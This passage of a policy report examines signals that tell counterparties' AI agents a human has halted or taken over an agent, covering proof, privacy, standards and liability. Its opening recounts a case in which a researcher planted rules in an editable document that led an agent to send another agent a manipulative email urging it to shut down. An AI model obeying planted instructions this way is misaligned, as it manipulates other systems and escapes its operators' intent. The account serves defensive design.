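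### Proving that a person stepped in

A valid signature shows that someone used the buyer's key, but not that the notice is true or that a person was involved. In another case in *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher persuaded Ash to follow rules stored in an online document that the researcher could still edit. The researcher later added an "Agents' Security Test Day", on which Ash was supposed to get other agents to shut down. Ash sent one of them a manipulative email to get it to do so. A signature on that email would have been valid because Ash really did send it.

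The buyer might lie as well. It could announce a human halt to gain time while it looks for a lower price. Several kinds of evidence would make this harder:

- **A separate stop button** could contain a chip that signs a notice only when someone presses it. This shows that the button moved, but not who moved it.
- **A security key** is a small device that an employee touches to approve a login, and some models also require a fingerprint or PIN. The harness could ask it to sign the hash of the notice, which would link the notice to a registered employee.
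- **Remote attestation** uses a processor's built-in key to certify which program is running. It could show that the buyer uses a known harness that reports a halt only after an employee's command.
- **An outside log** could record each notice as it is sent, so that the companies or an auditor can later compare it with the buyer's internal records.

None of this can show why the employee acted. A manager who wants to stall can tell an employee to press the override button, and the signal will be genuine.

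For most halts, the supplier does not need that much proof. If the buyer's system reports that its agent cannot confirm the order, the supplier should wait, whether a person or a spending limit stopped the agent. The buyer is also responsible for its own notices, and a contract can make it pay for false ones. Evidence about the person matters when that person wants to change something. After a takeover, the supplier needs to know that the employee who corrects the length has the authority to do so, not just that the employee is human.

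### How much proof is enough?

The certainty a supplier needs depends on how much harm a mistake would do. In a hypothetical example, suppliers receive 1,000 true halt notices and 500 forged ones, and cannot tell them apart. The probability that any one notice is true is then 1,000 ÷ 1,500, or about 0.67.

Ignoring a true notice costs 2,000 in spoiled goods and late deliveries. Responding to a forged one costs 100 if the supplier only pauses, but 5,000 if it cancels the order. Assume that either response prevents the whole loss when the notice is true and costs nothing extra. If *p* is the probability that the notice is true and *C* is the cost of responding to a forgery, responding is cheaper on average than ignoring the notice when:

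*p × 2,000 > (1 − p) × C*, which means *p > C ÷ (C + 2,000)*

| Response | Average cost when *p* is 0.67 | Better than ignoring when *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the notice | 1,333 | |
| Pause | 33 | 0.05 |
| Cancel the order | 1,667 | 0.71 |

The supplier should therefore pause, even though one notice in three is forged. Cancelling would cost more on average than ignoring every notice. If signatures removed nine out of ten forgeries, only 50 would remain and *p* would rise to 0.95. Cancelling would then cost 238 on average, far less than ignoring the notices, but pausing would still be cheaper. Cancelling makes sense only when the proof is strong and a pause would not prevent the loss.

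A notice to resume needs stronger proof than a notice to halt. Suppose waiting another hour costs 100 if the "resumed" notice is genuine, while cutting the units wastes goods worth 900 if it is false. The supplier should then proceed only if the notice is more than 90% likely to be genuine, since 900 ÷ (100 + 900) = 0.9.

These thresholds suggest a different response for each level of proof:

| Proof | Halt | Resumption, cancellation or new terms |
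|---|---|---|
| Unsigned message | Pause briefly and check | Do nothing until the buyer confirms |
| Valid signature from the buyer's harness | Hold irreversible steps while the notice is valid | Ask for a fresh reply and restate the terms before resuming; refer a cancellation or new terms to a person |
| Valid signature and an authorised employee's security key | Hold irreversible steps while the notice is valid | Act within that employee's authority |

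The supplier should check an unsigned notice by calling a number it already has on file, since a forger would put a false one in the contact field. The call serves the same purpose as the Polish dispatcher's conversation with the driver, and it keeps the pause short.

Pausing on weak proof also gives attackers an easy way to cause trouble. At the costs above, pausing remains worthwhile until there are 20,000 forgeries for every 1,000 true notices, but by then the forgeries cost suppliers two million in pauses. A supplier that finds that most of its unsigned notices are false should tell its customers it will accept only signed ones.

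## What would the signal reveal about people and companies?

Stronger proof that a person stepped in usually reveals more about that person. Suppose the buyer's employees approve override notices with security keys, and the supplier checks each key itself. The supplier can then see that the same employee halted the agent on Monday night and again on Saturday. The buyer could instead check the key internally and sign the notice only in the company's name. This hides which employee acted, but the supplier has to trust the buyer's claim that an authorised person was involved.

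### The person who steps in, and the person the agent works for

Override notices show working patterns even if they don't name anyone. After a year of them, a supplier would know when someone is on duty at the buyer's purchasing desk and how long human takeovers last. If only one employee works there, the supplier would know that employee's hours and holidays.

Where people work can be sensitive too. Companies that run driverless cars employ remote staff to help when the software gets stuck. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven of these companies about their remote workers. MLex's *US Senator Markey probes autonomous vehicle companies about remote operators* (2026) quotes his warning that hostile actors might physically take over centres abroad. Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, had disclosed that some of its remote staff were in the Philippines. According to Interaksyon's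 *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, a congressman then asked the Transportation Department to investigate.

An operator's own records contain much more than a notice would. Aurora (2026), which develops driverless trucks, told Markey that it records every remote-assistance session and links it to the worker's user ID. Waymo said in its reply that it measures its assistants' accuracy and speed, and that those who make a mistake lose their certification until they retrain. Employers have good reasons to keep such records, but people may hesitate to press stop if they expect each press to count against them.

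An agent may also work for a private individual. Suppose a tenant's agent is negotiating a lease, and a relative takes over on the day the tenant goes into hospital. From a notice limited to the lease, the landlord would learn only that a person had stepped in. With an open broadcast, an employer and an insurer could also see that all the tenant's tasks changed hands at the same moment, and might guess why. Motional, another robotaxi developer, sets a similar limit by giving its remote staff the view from the car's outside cameras but no pictures or sound from the cabin.

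### What a supplier could learn about the buyer

A supplier that counts 30 halts in 200 negotiations with a buyer's purchasing agent knows that people step in about 15% of the time. If nearly all the halts follow quotes above 950, the supplier also knows roughly what price starts to worry the buyer's staff, and it can quote 940 next time.

The delay between a halt and a human takeover reveals a company's staffing. If agents halted at night always wait until eight in the morning for a person to take over, nobody is on duty before then. A sudden halt of every task suggests a security incident, and an intruder who receives the notice learns that the company has detected something. The company might prefer to stay silent while it investigates, but its suppliers could meanwhile act on orders the intruder had altered.

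### A takeover twenty minutes before the deadline

The most direct way to exploit a notice is to raise the price. In this variant of the purchase, the supplier's offer of 90 units at 10 each closes at 17:00. At 16:40 an employee of the buyer takes over, and the sales agent receives a notice that a person is now in control. The agent could keep that person busy with questions until the offer lapses, then quote 11 each. The total would be 990, still within the buyer's limit of 1,000.

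Suppose each unit costs the supplier 8, so the supplier earns 180 on the order at the old price and 270 at the new one. Suppose also that the buyer is certain to accept the old price, and that the supplier loses the sale if the buyer refuses the new one. Raising the price then increases the supplier's expected profit only if the chance that the buyer accepts is above 180 ÷ 270, or about 67%.

| | Chance that the buyer accepts 11 | Average profit from asking 11 | Profit at 10 |
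|---|---|---|---|
| Before the notice | 50%, because the agent can quickly get other quotes | 135 | 180 |
| After the notice | 80%, because the employee has little time and may not know the other quotes | 216 | 180 |

The percentages are invented, but they illustrate how a truthful notice can make it worthwhile for a supplier to raise its price. A notice could also help the buyer, because employees can walk away from deals that an agent would have closed, and a supplier that fears this might hold its price or lower it. A supplier that often charges rushed employees more will also lose customers.

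The buyer could protect itself by reporting "halted" until the employee has read the terms, but the sales agent would then hold back questions that the employee might need to hear. A contract could extend any offer by an hour after a takeover, which would give buyers a reason to stage takeovers whenever they wanted more time. The supplier's harness could also hide notices from the model that sets prices, although the buyer could not easily check that it did.

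### Secrecy about human help in driverless cars

Companies already treat this kind of information as valuable. Senator Edward J. Markey asked the seven developers how often their remote staff help, and all seven declined to say, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo called the figures trade secrets that would show rivals its engineering progress, growth plans and how it serves customers. May Mobility said competitors could use its internal metrics to cause it substantial economic harm. Nuro also cited security and privacy.

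Such figures are hard to keep secret when a company publishes related ones. Waymo's letter marks the ratio of operators to vehicles as confidential, but it gives the number of assistants on duty, about 70, and the fleet size, over 3,000. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) printed the two numbers together. Dividing the fleet size by the number of assistants gives about 43 cars per assistant, counting cars that are parked or charging.

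The companies also argue that raw counts are misleading. Waymo's software resolves the vast majority of its own requests before an assistant answers, so the number of requests is a poor measure of how much it depends on people. May Mobility objected that companies do not measure sessions in a standard way. Both objections are better reasons to define the count carefully than to publish nothing. Motional did report that unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%, but without the total number of interactions, nobody can tell whether its cars need help less often.

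Tesla's case shows what publication can reveal. For about a year, of the companies reporting automated-driving crashes to the federal road-safety regulator, only Tesla blacked out every description, arguing that disclosure would harm it financially. In May 2026 it released all 17 descriptions. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes two crashes that the release made public, in which remote staff had taken control. One drove a car into a metal fence at 8 mph in July 2025, and another hit a construction barricade at 9 mph in January 2026. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* adds that both cars had a safety monitor at the wheel and no passengers. A third car hit a tree stump in Houston at 2 mph in May 2026.

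Electrek concluded that the descriptions mostly improved Tesla's record, because other drivers had caused most of the crashes. That weakens the claim that disclosure must do harm, although Tesla released old crash reports, not live notices. The reports also cannot show how often remote driving goes well, because Tesla does not publish the number of interventions.

What the signal reveals depends on how a takeover is defined. Tesla told Markey that its staff may drive a car remotely as a last resort, at up to 10 mph. Waymo and Aurora said that their staff only advise the software, which can reject the advice. A duty to announce takeovers would therefore cover Tesla's interventions but not most of Waymo's. Business agents have the same gap, since an employee who dictates every message to an agent has not formally taken over.

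### Identifiers that change

V2X cars switch between temporary identifiers, called pseudonyms, to make tracking harder. ETSI's *TR 103 415* (2025) reviews ways of changing them. Changing pseudonyms every five minutes is simple, but an eavesdropper can soon work out the interval. Random timing is harder to predict, but it does not help if only one car nearby changes its pseudonym.

*A survey on pseudonym changing strategies for Vehicular Ad-Hoc Networks* describes two ways to link old and new pseudonyms:

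- In syntactic linking, the observer notices which name changed. If three cars are on a road and only B1 disappears, the new B2 must be the same car.
- In semantic linking, the observer uses the contents of the messages. Even if all three cars change at once, their earlier positions and speeds show roughly where each should be next.

*A survey on pseudonym changing strategies for Vehicular Ad-Hoc Networks* (2017) says the only defence against semantic linking is to keep the observer from reading the messages for a while. A car can go silent after changing its pseudonym, but then it sends no safety messages. Cars can also change pseudonyms in mix-zones, areas such as busy junctions where they stop sharing their positions or encrypt them. *Cooperative Location Privacy in Vehicular Networks* (2020) argues that simple mix-zones are not enough. Its tracking algorithm uses location, speed and timing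 to match a car's last message before entering a zone with a message from a car leaving it.

The details of an order identify a purchasing agent much as a trajectory identifies a car. The supplier would recognise the customer that wants 90 units cut to a certain length, whatever pseudonym the agent used. Changing identifiers would mainly keep outsiders, such as a company relaying the messages, from linking one order to the next. An identifier that lasts for a single task is a reasonable compromise, because the supplier can still match a "resumed" signal to the earlier "halted" one.

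Aviation shows how hard it is to restrict a broadcast after sending it. Most aircraft in busy US airspace broadcast their position with a permanent address, which a public registry can link to an owner. At an owner's request, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes websites that use its data feed hide the aircraft, but hobbyists with their own receivers can still publish its flights. The FAA also offers temporary addresses that are not in the public registry, but enthusiasts have recognised private jets that use them, including Elon Musk's. Since 2025, private owners have also been able to ask the FAA to remove their names and postal addresses from its public web pages.

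Drone pilots objected to Remote ID because it shows anyone nearby where the pilot is. Tyler Brennan, who runs a drone shop, challenged the rule in court and lost in July 2022. The appeals court held that pilots generally cannot expect the location of a drone and its controls to stay private during a flight, but it did not rule out later challenges to how the authorities use the data. The FAA has fully enforced the rule since March 2024. Drone traffic services reveal less to each other, because they share detailed plans only where flights may overlap.

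### When a notice is personal data in the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A notice that names the employee who pressed stop is personal data. One that gives only "purchasing desk" may be too, if the supplier knows that a single person works there. If the agent acts for a private individual, almost any notice about it will be personal data. A notice that a large company's agent has stopped normally will not be, provided nothing in it points to a person.

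An override notice can be personal data for its sender but not for its receiver. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that coded data can be personal for an organisation that can decode it, but not for a recipient with no realistic way to identify anyone. If a buyer's agent sends a notice to a supplier's agent, and the buyer's log links that notice to an employee's login, the buyer holds personal data even if the supplier does not. The notice may become personal data for the supplier too if the employee later signs an email about the order, because the supplier could then connect the notice to a name.

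The GDPR would allow such notices if the buyer had a legal basis, probably its legitimate interest in preventing wasted work, and if it informed its employees, sent only what is necessary and deleted old records. Consent would be a weak basis, because employees often cannot freely refuse. Stricter rules apply to health data, and the EU Court of Justice held in 2022 that these can cover information that reveals someone's health only indirectly. A series of takeovers confined to clinic bookings might reveal health in this way.

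None of this protects the buyer's approval limit or its rate of halts, which are facts about the company, not a person. To keep them private, the buyer would need a confidentiality clause in its contract with the supplier.

### The cost of revealing less

| Measure | What it hides | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| No stated reason | Suspected faults, intrusions or illness | The supplier needs a separate warning if earlier messages may be false |
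| Addressed notice | The override, from rivals and strangers | Affected companies missing from the list learn nothing |
| New identifier for each task | Links between orders, from outsiders | Outsiders cannot spot a company that repeatedly misuses notices |
| Delayed publication | Current staffing and live negotiations | The record comes too late to prevent harm in that case |
| Aggregate reports | Individual people and deals | Rare but serious events disappear into the totals |

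Sending the override notice only to specific recipients protects the buyer least against the supplier, which has the most to gain when a human takes over in a hurry. Leaving the reason for the override out of the notice gives the buyer more protection against the supplier, and the buyer loses little by doing so if it keeps the reason in its own records.

Researchers can use delayed, aggregated records, but a supplier deciding whether to postpone a cut needs to know about a halt right away. Delay helps protect a negotiation, which is over within days, but is less useful for an approval limit, which may stay the same for years. Published records should therefore leave out prices, which could reveal the limit. They should also include the number of negotiations, because 30 halts in 200 negotiations is a much higher rate than 30 in 2,000. If one person handles all of an office's overrides, the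 office's totals show how often that person intervenes.

### What regulators and the public can learn

Outsiders have good reasons to want override records. In a report, Senator Edward J. Markey's office argues that the public cannot judge how autonomous a car is without knowing how often people help it. The report also cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote assistant gave it wrong information. Waymo had assured Markey that its software can reject bad advice, but the investigation showed that this safeguard can fail. Other developers would also want to know about such failures.

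Live notices to the parties directly affected would not have met this need. Regulators can miss problems that people on the street can plainly see. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) notes that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) knew of cars stuck in traffic only from social media and the news. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times and were once on hold for 53 minutes.

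California's new rules require companies to report when a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it. The reports include how many minutes the car stood there before a person drove it and whether it blocked emergency vehicles. During testing, companies must also report when a test driver takes over because a system has failed.

These reports replace an older requirement to list "disengagements", occasions when someone or something switched off the automated driving for safety or because it had failed. The California DMV explains in its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* that companies had been overreporting routine deactivations unrelated to safety. A regulator of business agents could likewise leave out brief pauses and ask for overrides that followed a serious error or failed to stop an action. By defining which overrides to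 count, the regulator would also answer May Mobility's objection that companies' figures are not comparable.

A regulator may need the original records as well as a company's summary. In October 2023 a car run by the robotaxi company Cruise dragged a pedestrian 20 feet. The DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had shown officials a video of the crash but paused it before the dragging. A similar safeguard for AI agents would be a complete log that the operator cannot alter and that investigators can open after an incident, even if suppliers and rivals cannot see it.

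## Who could set the standard and make rival developers follow it?

No AI law in force appears to require a company to tell its business partners that it has halted an agent. Some laws, the best known being the European Union's AI Act, do require that people be able to stop certain AI systems.

### The EU's stop button

The strictest parts of the Act cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. *Article 14*, on the European Commission's website, requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them. Under point 4(e), those people must be able to intervene or to interrupt the system through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that lets it halt "in a safe state".

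Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not mention other companies' agents. The Act does not define a safe state, so a lawyer could argue that a halt is not safe if another company's agents keep acting on a promise the halted system made. The Commission must write guidelines on applying Article 14 and could use them to recommend notices to other companies' agents, but guidelines can only interpret existing legal duties.

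The requirement also does not apply yet. It was due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, partly because the technical standards were late. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. A system on the market before the relevant date is generally exempt unless its design changes significantly. For AI safety components in machinery, which could include those in warehouse robots, the Commission must write matching requirements into separate rules.

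An agent that buys 90 units from a supplier would normally not count as high-risk at all.

The Act does require some notifications. According to *The Law of Stop*, a company using a high-risk system must suspend it if the company has reason to think the system presents a risk, and must inform the provider and the authorities. A provider that withdraws or corrects a system must inform the companies that distribute and use it. These notices go only to the authorities and to companies that provide, distribute or use the system, so a supplier negotiating with the system would not receive one, even if it had the most to lose from the stop.

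### Stop rules in other countries

Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found a binding stop requirement in only seven. Two are Korean, two are Chinese, and the others are the EU AI Act, a Vietnamese law and California's AI Transparency Act. Only the EU AI Act, the Vietnamese law and one of the Korean laws provide for stopping a system while it is running. The other four mostly provide for cutting off a service or withdrawing permission to use it.

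None of the forty fully explains how the parties should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve or when the system may restart. In Korea, for example, the head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people. The request may go to the provider, a user or another agency, so the law does not settle who should act.

Among the provisions that *The Law of Stop* describes, China's 2026 rules on human-like chat services come closest to an override signal. They require a provider to notify users before ending a service. This protects people who depend on the service, but it applies only to permanent closures, not to a pause of an hour.

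Newer American proposals focus on the power to stop AI systems. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, would require large developers to maintain the ability to stop a model from answering, cut off access and shut a system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order these steps after a serious incident. Developers would also have to preserve records, but the bill sets no conditions for restarting a system. It had not become law when Perez updated the survey in October. The voluntary accord that the White House and leading AI companies signed in September does not cover halting a running system.

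Perez would go further and require an interruption plan, agreed before deployment, that binds every party that must cooperate to stop an agent. This plan still wouldn't bind the supplier in the purchase, because the buyer can stop its own agent without the supplier's help. To get override signals, lawmakers would have to extend the plan to companies that a stop affects.

### Who could write the standard?

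*W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) names eight organisations working on agents, as well as various industry groups. It finds less duplication between the main standards bodies for the web (W3C) and the internet (IETF) than one might expect. The table compares the most likely candidates to standardise an override signal.

| Body | Who takes part | Relevant work | Can it compel developers? |
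|---|---|---|---|
| Linux Foundation | Mainly technology companies and independent programmers | Hosts A2A and MCP | No, but it hosts the protocols that many agents already use |
| IETF | Individuals, many of them employed by technology companies | Has considered a group on agent communication | No |
| NIST, the US standards agency | Government staff working with industry | Runs an initiative on agent standards | No, but other agencies can put its standards into contracts |
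| ISO and IEC, the global standards bodies | National standards bodies and their experts | Publish ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI | No, unless a law or contract adopts the standard |
| CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies | National standards bodies in Europe | Write standards to support the AI Act | Not directly, but compliance with their standards can count as evidence of compliance with the Act |

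The Linux Foundation is the most practical host for the signal standard, because the format in the earlier example is an A2A extension. Google moved A2A there in June 2025, and Anthropic moved the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to a fund under the same foundation that December. MCP's *Agents Charter* sets up a working group on agents and acknowledges that delegation and long-running work still depend on ad hoc conventions. A shared notice for human overrides would help fill that gap, although the charter does not propose one.

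The IETF could write a format that works with both protocols. At a meeting in Vienna on 23 July 2026, it asked participants whether to form a working group on agent communication. The draft minutes record several non-binding shows of hands (IETF, 2026).

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the need for agents to work together clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Should the IETF form the group? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
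| Is the proposed scope right? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Would you write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Would you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

More than three times as many people offered to work on the documents as offered to implement them. Some of the volunteers may not work for companies that make agents, but a standard needs people to write it and people to implement it.

The discussion also covered problems related to overrides. One presentation gave the example of a traveller who cancels the hotel for a business trip but keeps the flight, so some agents must stop while others continue. A participant pointed out that revoking a session is harder than starting one, especially once the agent is no longer available. Another asked why the people behind A2A and MCP, which already manage context at scale, would rebuild their protocols on a new layer. In its slides for the meeting,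 the IETF acknowledged that it can coordinate with those projects but "cannot direct" them.

NIST has chosen a supporting role. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) says the initiative aims to help industry develop standards, support open-source protocols, and advance research on agents' security and identity. NIST presents the initiative as a way to avoid a fragmented market that would slow adoption.

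The European bodies have the strongest indirect power. If they write a standard for an AI Act requirement and the Commission accepts it, a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet that requirement. Companies value that certainty, and according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the high-risk rules were postponed partly so that standards could be ready first. But a standard for Article 14 would mainly need to cover stopping the system. If the committee added a duty to inform counterparties, companies could object that the law does not require it.

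Voluntary cooperation can still work in an emergency. When the Conficker worm spread from late 2008, security companies, domain registries and service providers worked together to contain it. A participant quoted in *The Law of Stop* said the group "couldn't force anyone" to act, because members would have left. An override signal would depend on the same goodwill from rival developers every day, without an emergency.

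### How other signals spread

Ships and aircraft adopted their signals largely because they had to. In 2000 IMO's member states agreed to make AIS compulsory on larger ships, and after the attacks of September 2001 they brought the main deadline forward to the end of 2004. Port inspectors can detain a ship that lacks required equipment, so an owner who refuses to install it may lose access to the ports where the ship earns money.

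In aviation, a 1986 collision over Cerritos, California, sped up the adoption of collision-avoidance rules. An airliner hit a small plane whose transponder did not report its altitude, and 82 people died. Congress then required collision-avoidance equipment on larger airliners, and the FAA required altitude-reporting transponders on most aircraft near the busiest airports. Both rules were needed because the airliners' equipment, called TCAS, can issue a climb or descent instruction only if the other aircraft reports its altitude.

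The FAA later required most aircraft in busy airspace to broadcast their position. It published the rule in 2010 and enforced it from January 2020, so owners had almost ten years' notice of a fixed technical requirement and a firm deadline. The FAA also offered some owners of small planes $500 towards the cost.

American carmakers never had that certainty about V2X. In January 2017, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) proposed requiring new cars to exchange safety messages by radio. It argued that the market would not achieve this alone, since the first buyers would meet few other cars that could receive their messages. Carmakers disagreed about which of two incompatible radio technologies to use. In 2020 the communications regulator gave more than half of the reserved radio band to other uses, such as Wi-Fi, and backed the newer technology for the rest. NHTSA withdrew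 its proposal in 2023.

VDA 5050, first published in 2019, spread without a mandate. The two associations behind it represent carmakers, which buy many warehouse robots, and the companies that build the robots. A robot maker that ignores the standard may lose customers. According to VDA, anyone can suggest a change in a public repository, and the two associations decide whether to include it. They no longer recommend or develop older versions.

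Each success depended on a port, an aviation authority or a customer that could reject noncompliant equipment. No authority controls entry to the market for business agents, but a large buyer or an online marketplace can decide which agents it deals with. That makes VDA 5050 the more useful precedent.

Agents also have an advantage over cars, because companies often deal with the same suppliers for years. If a buyer and one supplier both adopt the signal, it works for them at once, even if no other company uses it. A driver mostly encounters unfamiliar cars, and so benefits little until a large share of all cars can communicate.

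### The cost of going first

The company that sends a notice bears most of the burden, while its partners often get most of the benefit. In the purchase, the notice would save the supplier's material, but the buyer would have to build the software and reveal when its staff step in. The developer of the buyer's agent might also lose sales. If its harness reports every halt and a rival's does not, the rival's agent will look more dependable even if people override it just as often.

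An invented example shows how this can hold back a useful standard. A buyer has 200 suppliers. For each supplier that can read the buyer's notices, the signal prevents losses of 50 a year, 20 for the buyer and 30 for the supplier. The software costs the buyer 1,200 a year, and the buyer expects to pay another 1,600 in higher prices because suppliers will learn from the notices when its staff are under pressure.

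If *s* is the share of suppliers that can read the notices, the buyer gains from adopting only when:

*200 × 20 × s > 1,200 + 1,600*, which means *s > 0.70*

The higher prices are a loss to the buyer but an equal gain to its suppliers, so they cancel out for the group as a whole. Leaving aside what the suppliers spend on software, the companies gain together when:

*200 × 50 × s > 1,200*, which means *s > 0.12*

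If between 12% and 70% of suppliers can read the signal, it is worth having, but the buyer will not send it, so suppliers have little reason to get ready for it. Reducing what the notice reveals would help more than making the software cheaper. Without the 1,600 in higher prices, the buyer would adopt the signal once 30% of its suppliers could read it.

A supplier that expects the notices to save it money could also pay for them, perhaps through a small discount. This is easiest between regular partners and would be awkward for a company that deals with thousands of others just once a year each.

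### Purchasing rules and tests

A large buyer can solve much of this problem by requiring every supplier to support the signal. In the example, *s* would rise to 1 and the buyer would gain a net 1,200 a year. Governments can do the same. US federal agencies, for instance, generally have to use encryption products that pass tests against a NIST standard, which gives manufacturers a reason to have their products tested.

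If a standard depends on purchasing power, the stronger party may demand notices without giving any. A supermarket chain could require its suppliers to announce every human takeover without announcing its own. A model contract with the same duties for both sides would make this harder to justify, but the chain would not have to use it.

Buyers also need to know whether a product that claims to support the signal does so. A test laboratory could connect two agents and check that:

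- the harness sends a notice within a set time after someone presses stop;
- the receiving harness blocks an irreversible step and lets unrelated work continue;
- the receiver rejects an old or altered notice;
- work resumes only after both sides have restated the terms.

These checks should give fairly stable results because they test ordinary software more than a model's judgement. They could not show whether a company keeps its list of open tasks up to date or whether its staff use the stop button instead of an informal workaround.

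Official testing of agents has barely begun. The European Union's 2026 regulation lets organisations that assess high-risk systems apply for approval in a category that includes "Agentic AI". Connecticut plans a voluntary pilot from 2027 to 2030 in which up to five independent organisations will check AI models against risk standards. According to *The Law of Stop*, a company could use the results as evidence in certain lawsuits over personal injury or property damage, but not in enforcement cases brought by the state. A similar rule for override signals would reward companies that pass a test without making it compulsory.

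### Who pays for a missed, false or ignored signal?

The law already gives companies a reason to announce that a human agent has lost authority. In many legal systems, a company that dismisses a sales agent can remain bound by deals the agent later makes with customers who reasonably believe the agent still works there. To protect itself, the company has to tell those customers that the agent has left.

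Britain's Partnership Act 1890 distinguishes addressed notice from open broadcast. When a partner leaves a firm, people who already deal with the firm may treat that person as a partner until they have notice of the change. For people who have never dealt with the firm, an announcement in the *London Gazette*, an official newspaper, is enough. AI software is not a legal agent as a partner is, but a court or legislator could apply the same reasoning to a purchasing agent that a human has halted.

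The outcome would currently depend mostly on the contract, and also on the country. The table shows the likely outcome in the hypothetical purchase if the contract does not mention override signals.

| What went wrong | Likely position | What a contract could add |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer sent no notice and the supplier cut the units before confirmation | The supplier bears the loss, because it started early at its own risk | A payment from the buyer if it missed an agreed deadline for the notice |
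| The buyer sent a false halt notice | The buyer may have to pay if it deceived the supplier or was careless | A fixed charge, and no charge for honest mistakes corrected quickly |
| A stranger forged the notice | The supplier probably bears the cost of its pause and can pursue the forger | A rule that the buyer answers for notices signed with its key |
| The supplier ignored a genuine notice | The supplier will struggle to recover a loss it could have avoided | A duty to postpone irreversible steps for a limited time |

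If the buyer had formally confirmed the order, the first and last rows would be different. The supplier would be cutting units the buyer had agreed to buy, and could often claim their price or its own losses. Many courts would still reduce the claim if the supplier kept spending money after learning that the buyer no longer wanted the units.

Liability gives companies a reason to send notices, but badly designed rules could make the signal less useful. If the buyer owes 900 for a missed notice and nothing for an unnecessary one, its harness will report every brief pause, and suppliers will start to ignore the notices. If only false notices carry a penalty, companies will avoid sending any. A contract could set a modest penalty for both errors and protect senders who believed their notices were accurate.

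It can also be hard to establish which company made the error, because the buyer may use one firm's model, another firm's harness and a third firm's servers. In *Problem Statement for Observability, Intervention and Control (I&C) in Multi-Agent Autonomous Networks*, Wu (2026) warns that when telecoms operators buy agent controls from several vendors, accountability becomes difficult to enforce by technical means or by contract. The supplier should not have to work out which company was at fault. It can hold the buyer responsible, and the buyer can claim against its own vendors if its contracts allow.

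Consumer law will not make developers follow a standard. The EU's new product liability rules cover software placed on the market from 9 December 2026, but they protect individuals and exclude damage to property used only for business. At the IETF meeting, a participant asked whether the proposed framework would identify an agent's owner for legal liability, and said the American Bar Association was interested. An override signal that names the operator would provide part of that information.

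### What may rivals tell each other?

Competition law restricts what rival companies may tell each other, especially about future prices, output or purchases. A notice from a buyer to its own supplier is fairly low-risk, since the two are not competitors in that deal. An open broadcast is riskier. If five competing steel buyers announced every halt to each other, each could adjust its offers when the others stopped buying. A shared server that collected notices from all five could have the same effect, even if the buyers never communicated directly.

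Keeping prices and reasons out of the notice therefore protects companies legally as well as commercially. A shared server should pass each notice only to the companies involved and not give customers live totals for their rivals.

Rivals may also break competition law through the way they adopt a standard. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a standard is unlikely to be a problem if anyone can take part in setting it, the procedure is transparent, everyone can use the result on fair terms and nobody has to comply with it. The last condition makes it harder to establish a signal that works only if many companies send it. Developers can safely publish a common format and each decide to support it, but they would run more risk if they agreed to refuse business with any developer that did not. A legislator could require developers to support the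 signal without creating that risk. A single buyer can generally do the same in its own contracts, unless it is powerful enough for the law to limit its demands.

AI companies have a recent reason to be careful about working together on a standard. In September 2026, the Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. That case is about the pace of development, while an override signal only reports a pause in one task and leaves each company free to build what it likes. Even so, the developers' lawyers would probably want an open standards body to run the meetings and publish the minutes.
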